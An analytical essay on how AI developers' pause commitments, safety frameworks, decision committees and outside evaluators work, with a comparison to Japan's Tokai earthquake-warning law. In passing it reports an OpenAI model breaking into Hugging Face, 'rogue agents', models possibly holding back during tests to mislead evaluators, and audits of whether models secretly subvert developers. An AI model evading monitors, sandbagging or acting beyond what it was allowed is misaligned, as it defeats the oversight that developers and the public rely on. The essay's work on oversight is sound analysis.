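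In April 2026 Anthropic added a non-binding statement of intent to the appendix, saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. The company called this a clarification, as it had always been free to pause.

A company can pause without having promised to. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, without announcing that any of its written conditions applied. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the training delay proactive and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it.

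More changes are likely. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic said in its roadmap of 19 October that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. The company plans to have a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027.

### The dispute over the dropped pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If the careful companies stop and the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

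In the pause rule from the previous section, L, the harm a pause would avoid, is smaller when a competitor has an equally dangerous model. Anthropic goes further and suggests that pausing could make the world less safe. If so, L is negative and no test result would justify a pause. Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that its position at the frontier still does more good than harm. It may be right, because a company with a leading model can show what good safeguards look like and put pressure on others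 to match them, but it's hard to see how an outsider could measure and compare the two effects.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out Anthropic's separate argument that its old policy discouraged honesty about test results. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. This could have misled the public about the risk. If declaring a threshold crossed has less severe consequences, the company can more easily be candid.

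I find this argument plausible but incomplete.

The incentive has partly moved to other judgements, because Anthropic can now avoid a duty to delay by finding that a competitor is close behind. Despite the old incentive, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on uncertain evidence, but those safeguards cost far less than a pause would have.

Critics object mainly that Anthropic dropped a promise people had relied on. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, argues that Anthropic's old text clearly set out when the company would pause and presented this as unconditional. The commenter argues that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others made similar promises, it could have written that, and calls the change to a conditional policy "massive".

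The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the move away from hard commitments, for which its author takes "significant responsibility". The author replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. But the author concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

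Both sides seem to be right about the text. The pledge was clear about when Anthropic would stop, but Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. Its force came from the embarrassment of abandoning it, which did not prevent the change. Governments are perhaps better off learning this now than when a dangerous model is already in training. But employees and journalists could hold the company to the old wording, and the new wording gives them much less to hold it to.

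A conditional promise could work better than an unconditional one if several developers made it and could check on each other. Each could then stop without fearing that the others would overtake it. But if every company waits for strong evidence that its competitors are safe before accepting a duty to delay, and none has produced that evidence, no company has to delay. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

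### OpenAI's Critical level and the promised rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two main levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

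Reaching the Critical level does not by itself require a halt. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI then set out the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model.

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

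OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix rest on the same concern but treat uncertainty about competitors differently. OpenAI needs evidence about a competitor before it can loosen its requirements, while Anthropic needs evidence about its competitors before it has any duty to delay. If neither company can find out what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's requirements stay in force and Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter on paper, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions for using it.

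On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The evidence that Astra might be Critical and the break-in at Hugging Face had led it to this conclusion.

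OpenAI introduced one firm rule before the new text was ready. The rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring checks every token (a small piece of text) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

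This rule needs less interpretation than a capability threshold, though staff still have to decide whether a model is as capable as Sol, and someone has to judge what an alert means.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework, and it was still applying the existing one when it classified Astra in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed industry-wide standards that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They also want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour.

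A developer can measure perplexity during training, before anyone has built a test for a particular danger. But two models with similar perplexity can behave very differently once developers have trained them to use tools and carry out long tasks. The proposal would also bind nobody until other developers or governments adopted it.

### How outside assessors grade the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on every one. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

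Their ideal framework resembles an if-then commitment. The company chooses an indicator of risk, such as a test score, and an indicator of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level. The company should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if it cannot reach that safeguard level, and to staying paused until it can.

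No company came close to this ideal. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would have scored only 39%. The paper suggests that companies can copy good governance from older industries but may still have to invent good ways of analysing AI risk.

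Most companies avoided committing to a pause, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a definition, outsiders cannot tell when a company should have paused, even if they have all its test results. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors', and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

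This vagueness may matter legally because California's Senate Bill 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that breaks a promise to pause could be fined, but it runs little risk if it promised only to consider pausing. The law could therefore encourage companies to make weaker promises, unless regulators also set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

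Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so the scores don't rank how safely the companies behave. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could ignore an excellent framework, or stop work for good reasons that aren't in its framework, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Frameworks can also change quickly. Less than three months after the assessment first appeared, Anthropic, which had the highest score, replaced its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

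## How declarations by officers and experts work as triggers

Because the frameworks leave much to judgement, a pause can depend on a declaration, such as OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. Experts can weigh evidence that no single score captures, such as a strange log or a safeguard that failed once. They can also be wrong, slow or worried about their jobs. How much these weaknesses matter depends largely on the rules for making declarations.

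### What the rules have to settle

The people who write those rules have to settle six points:

- Who may call for a declaration. If only the chief executive can, an engineer who sees something alarming has to persuade the chief executive first.
- What evidence the decision-makers see. A committee that reads only a summary depends on whoever wrote it.
- How they decide. One objection may be enough to stop work, or it may take a majority or everyone.
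- By when. A committee that takes a month cannot stop a training run that ends in a week.
- Who can overrule them. If an executive can reject the committee's finding, the executive makes the real decision.
- What the declaration obliges. The company may have to stop work, add safeguards or just publish a report.

Developers also have to choose whether work goes ahead by default until someone objects, or waits until someone approves it. If a committee is divided or slow, the model goes ahead under the first rule and waits under the second.

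### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. The first edition, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* from December 2023, also made the group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies.

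The group's members are safety leaders, so they probably feel less pressure to release a model than the product teams do. But they work for the executives who can overrule them. The board committee is further from that pressure, though it only oversees the decision.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying models. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding, unless their case relies heavily on competitors' risks.

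The trust is the most independent of these bodies. In a 2023 description quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it had designed the trust to insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in the company, and that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees therefore have some power over the board, which oversees the chief executive, but they don't routinely approve each model.

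The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches, and these roles could conflict. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can send their reports to an executive who does not work under the officer. If a report concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. But these channels are for breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the company is following the policy but still taking too much risk can criticise the Risk Report, which at least 200 employees see in full, but the chief executive and the officer need not act on that criticism.

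Outside reviewers enter the process after the two executives have made their decision. Anthropic sends them the Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A full outside review is required only if the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

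Anthropic also has a deadline for models that it uses only internally. If such a model poses significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it does. A slow determination therefore delays publication.

Google DeepMind reveals less about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company releases a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The one-paragraph governance section does not name this body, although the February 2025 edition gave three councils as examples. One critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

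Other company documents partly fill the gap. Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and that an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most human work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page also lists a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and a vice-president, and an AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Some of the Alphabet board members may be outsiders, but insiders lead the other bodies.

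If Google DeepMind's governance function refused to accept the risk, that would block external release and, for models that might speed up AI research or undermine human control, high-risk internal use. Training could continue, because Google DeepMind requires only adequate protection of the weights for further development. If staff decide after an early alert that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold, they may change the alert level instead of stopping. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but it means that the people who receive the alert can also change the level that triggers it.

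No one with the final say at these companies is independent of the people who want to release models. The chief executives have to care about revenue as well as safety, and the safety officers and advisers work for the chief executives. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's board committee can check executives' decisions, but usually only after they are made.

### How many votes it should take

Nobody knows how often an officer or expert would recognise a dangerous model, for the same reason that no test has a known hit rate. A simple example can still show how much the voting rule matters. Suppose five experts each spot a real danger 70% of the time, raise a false alarm 10% of the time, and make their mistakes independently.

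If one voice is enough to stop work, the committee misses a danger only when all five miss it, which happens 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). It therefore catches 99.8% of dangers. It also stops harmless models 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), because any one expert can raise a false alarm. With a majority rule, the hit rate is the chance that three, four or five experts spot the danger:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%.

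The same calculation with 10% in place of 70% gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The last column below assumes, as in the earlier example, that 2% of models are dangerous.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Chance that a stopped model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 41% | 4.7% |
| Two | 97% | 8.1% | 20% |
| Three (a majority) | 84% | 0.9% | 67% |
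| Four | 53% | 0.05% | 96% |
| Five (unanimity) | 17% | 0.001% | 99.7% |

A committee that must agree unanimously to stop work is almost never wrong when it does, but it lets through five out of six dangerous models. If the committee must instead agree unanimously to release a model, any one member can block the release, as under the one-voice rule.

The best rule depends on how much worse a disaster is than a pause. If exactly one of five experts objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.18%. With exactly two objections it is 3.6%, and with exactly three it is 44%. Under the earlier pause rule, a committee that considers a disaster 20 times as bad as a pause should wait for three objections. Two are enough if it considers a disaster more than 28 times as bad, and one is enough only above about 570 times. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions of people might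 put the ratio above that, and would want every expert to have a veto.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters how Anthropic resolves disagreements between its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Suppose each is as accurate as the experts in the example. If either can block a model, they stop 91% of dangerous models and 19% of harmless ones. If both must agree to block it, they stop 49% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones.

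Giving an executive the power to reject advice also lowers the hit rate. If the five experts vote by majority and a sixth, equally accurate person has to accept their recommendation before work stops, the hit rate falls from 84% to 59%. OpenAI's leaders similarly decide after receiving advice, though they could also order a stop that nobody recommended.

### Shared evidence and shared employers

These figures depend heavily on the experts' mistakes being independent. Experts at one company usually read the same test results, prepared by the same staff. If a model holds back during testing, the results can mislead all of them at once.

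Suppose that in half of all cases the five experts follow the same briefing and vote the same way, and in the other half they judge independently. Each expert is as accurate as before, but a majority vote now catches 77% of dangers instead of 84%, and its false-alarm rate rises from 0.9% to 5.4%. The chance that a stopped model is dangerous falls from 67% to 22%. If the experts always follow the same briefing, every voting rule catches 70% of dangers with a 10% false-alarm rate, the same as a single expert.

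A shared employer can make all the experts more reluctant to object. Suppose this reduces each expert's hit rate to 50% and false-alarm rate to 3%, and their mistakes are again independent. A majority catches only half of the dangers. If the company lowers the threshold from three votes to two, the committee catches 81% of them and raises false alarms 0.8% of the time, which is almost as good as a majority of unbiased experts. A company that suspects its staff of leaning towards release could therefore correct for this without replacing anyone.

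The correction doesn't work if the pressure silences everyone about the same model. Five employees may speak freely about most models but all keep quiet about the one the chief executive has promised to investors. Staff can also be biased toward declaring a danger if they expect more blame for missing one than for causing a delay.

Anthropic's outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, but they judge a report that the company wrote. They can spot weak reasoning in the report, though they will find it much harder to notice that nobody ran a particular test. Outsiders who could choose their own tests and read the raw records would add more independent evidence, even if they were no better at judging it.

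### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI has also tied a stop to a judgement about another project's progress. In its Charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

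This trigger is a forecast, and the clause does not name anyone to make it. Two forecasters who put the chance at 45% and 55% hardly disagree, but only the second would invoke the promise. OpenAI would also have to judge that its rival was safety-conscious and closer to AGI than OpenAI itself, so it would never have to act on the promise while it believed it was ahead. It would probably have to make that judgment without seeing the rival's best models.

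Even if OpenAI did act, AI development might not slow down, because OpenAI would stop competing with the leading project and start helping it, which could speed up that project's work. The aim is to prevent a race in which nobody has time for safety precautions, and one cooperative project might well be safer than two rivals. But the rest of the world would still need a way to tell whether that project should pause.

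The promise still seems to stand, as the Charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman published a newer statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". Alignment means getting an AI to do what its developers intend. The newer statement is closer to a pause than the Charter's promise, because it is about unsolved problems instead of a rival's lead. But it gives no probability or deadline, and does not specify who decides whether a problem is serious or a solution is sufficient. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the Charter clause for any rival.

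### The panel that was to verify AGI

For about six months, a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for outside experts to check a declaration that would have affected money and intellectual property.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report that they had agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than a comparison with human abilities, but it has little to do with danger, since a model that helps terrorists may earn very little.

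In October 2025 the companies changed the process. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also keep its rights to models and products, including those built after AGI, through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI. The announcement did not require anyone to stop training or releasing models, and it did not say who would choose the panel, what test the panel would use or how long it would have.

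The panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so the main danger was that OpenAI would declare too early. With safety, developers usually have the opposite incentive, so they are more likely to declare too late or not at all. A panel that can only verify a developer's declarations can't prevent this. To trigger a pause, it would need the power to make a declaration itself and enough access to know when to do so.

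The panel seems to have lost its purpose before it had anything to verify. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, its payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this.

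### A letter from employees and a survey of experts

Experts can also speak publicly without any formal role. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Semafor, the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and senior executives at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, called for "technical and governance tools" to "buy time to address emerging risks".

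The signatories know more than most outsiders about unreleased models, and many were arguing against their employers' short-term interests. Their support for more time is evidence that people inside the companies are worried. But a request for tools to buy time does not oblige anyone to stop work on a particular model. Some signatories could do far more through their own jobs. Dario Amodei, who signed along with more than 1,200 others, is one of the two people who make the final decision at Anthropic.

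A letter may still matter by changing what governments and companies think they can do. Semafor reports that President Trump raised the possibility of further controls after the letter and the news of OpenAI's rogue agents, though the effects of the two are hard to separate.

A survey can collect more precise opinions. Semafor also reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. For 18 of the categories, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harms.

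These figures are alarming, but the definition covers very different events. A bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Few people would halt an industry to avoid a 10% chance of such a loss, but many would do so to avoid a million deaths.

The figures for separate categories are also difficult to combine. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same event would set off all of them, the chance would be 10%. A developer applying the pause rule also needs to know the chance that its own next model is dangerous, which is a different figure. Experts could be right that a catastrophe before 2030 is likely without knowing which model will cause it.

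There is also some reason to doubt the numbers. Experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the virus-making trial. They may not overestimate every AI risk this way, but nobody has yet been able to check forecasts of catastrophe against a record.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see far more evidence than people who answer a survey. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

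Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank supervisor, however, works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement can give a warning and perhaps publish it, but the company still decides whether to stop.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. They will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in OpenAI's words as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, has described the terms in detail:

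| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader review of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
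| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns |

With this access, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model could partly check the second claim, but could hardly check the first or third.

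Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's ability to say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something is a valuable protection, though readers may be unable to tell whether the missing fact was trivial or serious.

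METR will set its own priorities within the one training run. It had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

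Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that their terms do not meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators work on short engagements, have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages and are limited in whom they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. They also see the terms as a retreat, and argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI says it fired the three for sharing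 information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Being fired may have given them a grievance, but Mowshowitz also worries that the firings will discourage the remaining staff from talking openly to evaluators.

OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has not yet settled on norms for this work. It calls the agreements a first phase and ties them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September and that provides for independent assessment of safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they do not provide employee-level access in any ordinary sense, so the critics seem right about the pledge, at least for now.

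OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also see how test results inform decisions to release models. Transluce could then compare what OpenAI's decision-makers knew with what they decided, but it would still have no power to change the decision.

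## How expert declarations have worked for earthquakes and epidemics

AI companies have made too few declarations to judge how well their committees make them. Seismologists and public health officials have worked under formal declaration rules for much longer. The closest parallel to a pause commitment is a 1978 Japanese law under which a committee of scientists watched for a warning sign that nobody had validated. A declaration would have halted activity across a whole region. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a looser system for epidemics and has used it several times, often late.

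### Japan's Tokai law

The Tokai region lies on the Pacific coast between Tokyo and Osaka. An ocean plate pushes under the land there, and strain builds up until the boundary between them breaks. In 1969 the seismologist Kiyoo Mogi pointed out that nearby stretches of the boundary had broken in the 1940s, while the Tokai stretch had not broken since 1854. In 1976 another seismologist, Ishibashi, proposed a model of the expected earthquake. According to NISTEP, a Japanese science policy institute, the government relied on Ishibashi's theory when it passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act in 1978.

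The government assumed that scientists would be able to see the earthquake coming. They expected part of the boundary to start sliding slowly shortly before it broke, which would deform the ground enough for sensitive instruments to detect. Mogi (2004), in *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake*, and an official outline published by Japanese Law Translation, a government website, describe what would then follow:

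1. Strain gauges and other instruments across the region send readings to the Japan Meteorological Agency, which monitors them continuously.
2. If the agency sees something abnormal, it convenes the Earthquake Assessment Committee, a panel that advises its director general.
3. The committee decides whether a great earthquake is imminent. The test, in a summary of the act held by the Nippon Foundation, is a "substantially great possibility" of one.
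4. If the director general agrees, he reports the finding to the prime minister.
5. The prime minister calls a cabinet meeting and, with the cabinet's consent, issues the declaration.
6. Local authorities, railways, hospitals and businesses carry out plans that they have already written.

The plans set out most of the response in advance. Trains would stop and the police would keep traffic out of the region. Banks, post offices and department stores would close, hospitals would stop seeing outpatients, and schools would send children home. Authorities would also evacuate people from places exposed to tsunamis or landslides, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Its sample announcement described a danger "within two or three days". The designated area covered 170 municipalities in six prefectures. Mogi compared the measures to martial law and doubted that the country could function under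 them for more than a few days.

The act was clearer than most AI frameworks about who would decide and what would happen next. The prime minister also had to tell the public immediately what the prediction was based on and have the head of the agency explain the technical details. But the act, as reproduced in slides by the seismologist Robert Geller for the Caltech Heritage Project, set no time limit on a declaration. To end one, the prime minister had to conclude that the danger had passed and take a second declaration to the cabinet. If the ground had moved slightly and then stopped, someone would have had to say that no earthquake was coming while millions of people waited to return to work.

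### A precursor that nobody had seen

Mogi, who sat on the committee from its creation and chaired it from 1991, thought its task was close to impossible. Very few past earthquakes anywhere had followed an unmistakable precursor, and the signals that instruments had picked up were usually unclear. In reliable records, the Tokai stretch had broken only as part of larger earthquakes. Surveyors had measured ground levels just before the 1944 earthquake, but their data were limited and came from a different stretch. A large part of the expected source area was under the sea, where there were too few instruments.

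The committee therefore started without a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and it never obtained either. No prime minister ever issued a declaration, and the region remained what a Japan Times column (2018) called "stubbornly quiescent" for 40 years. This record can't show whether the warning system worked, because a perfect system and a useless one would both have produced it.

Mogi mainly objected to the choice between a full shutdown and nothing. The law encouraged officials to take every anomaly seriously, so they might shut the region down when a milder warning would have been enough. But they also knew what a false alarm would cost, so they might wait for unmistakable signs and fail to warn people before the earthquake. In 1987 he proposed an intermediate "gray" warning, under which trains and road traffic would slow instead of stopping, and schools, banks and hospitals would stay open.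 The social and economic cost would fall from "very high" to "low".

Officials replied that the government should not act unless it knew whether the situation was black or white. Some critics told Mogi that scientists should stay out of administration. He answered that a committee could not just report its finding within a framework that did not fit the evidence and leave the rest to administrators who knew little about earthquakes. He resigned in March 1996 to draw public attention to the problem. In July 2003, 16 years after his proposal, the agency decided to add a cautionary stage.

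The system lost its scientific basis in 2017, when a government panel concluded that nobody could predict the time, place and size of a Nankai Trough earthquake with high certainty. (The Tokai stretch is the eastern end of this 800-kilometre undersea trench.) Geller's slides translate the conclusion as "reliable earthquake prediction is impossible", though the Japanese original says only that it is difficult. The panel also called for a review of measures that assumed prediction was possible. A Japan Times editorial (2017) welcomed this and cited the earthquakes of 1995, 2011 and 2016 as evidence against prediction. The act stayed in force, but *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) describes the change as the end of a "deterministic" programme and the start of openly "uncertain" information.

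### Advisories that state a probability

The new system covers the whole trough, and it mostly starts from an earthquake that has already happened. One large earthquake makes another more likely nearby for a while, and seismologists can count how often this has occurred. The Cabinet Office's *Preparedness for Nankai Trough Major Earthquakes* sets out two levels of notice:

| Notice | What sets it off | Stated chance of a great earthquake within a week | What the government asks for |
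|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary | 7 in 103, or about 7% | For a week, people who could not escape a tsunami in time evacuate, and others check their preparations. A week at the advisory level follows |
| Advisory | Magnitude 7 to 8 on the boundary, or 7 or more close by | One in a few hundred | A week of checking preparations, with voluntary evacuation |
| Advisory | An abnormal slow slip of the boundary | No figure | Checking preparations until the slip has stopped for as long as it lasted |

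In an ordinary week the Cabinet Office puts the chance of a great earthquake at about one in 1,000. The figure for a warning comes from 103 past earthquakes of about magnitude 8, seven of which were followed by another great earthquake within a week. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%. AI developers have no comparable count for any of their tests. The advisory figure, one in 300, comes from earthquakes around the world because Japan's own records could not have produced it. Earthquakes that call for an advisory strike the trough about once in 15 years, so at that rate a great earthquake would follow one of them only about once in 4,500 years.

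The slow slip in the last row most closely resembles the old Tokai precursor. The Cabinet Office says that nobody has ever observed this case and that there is no established way to quantify the danger. The same kind of evidence that would once have stopped the bullet trains now leads the government to ask people to check their furniture and emergency supplies. This milder response seems reasonable because nobody has validated the signal.

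The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the southern island of Kyushu. Naoshi Hirata, the seismologist who chairs the assessment panel, put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following week at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. The criteria had been fixed in advance (*On the alert issued on 8 August 2024*, 2024), so the panel did not have to decide under pressure how large an earthquake should count. Two scientists quoted in AFP's *Japan's 'megaquake' warning explained* (2024) told people not to panic and said that even when the risk of a second earthquake is raised, "it is still always low".

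Many people did more than the government had asked. Yamaguchi (2024) described widespread confusion and a beach in Miyazaki prefecture left empty by a swimming ban. China Daily (2024) reported that the prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and AFP (2026) that shoppers bought up rice and holidaymakers cancelled hotel bookings. The agency lifted the advisory after a week without a great earthquake. The disruption and losses were far smaller than those of a Tokai shutdown.

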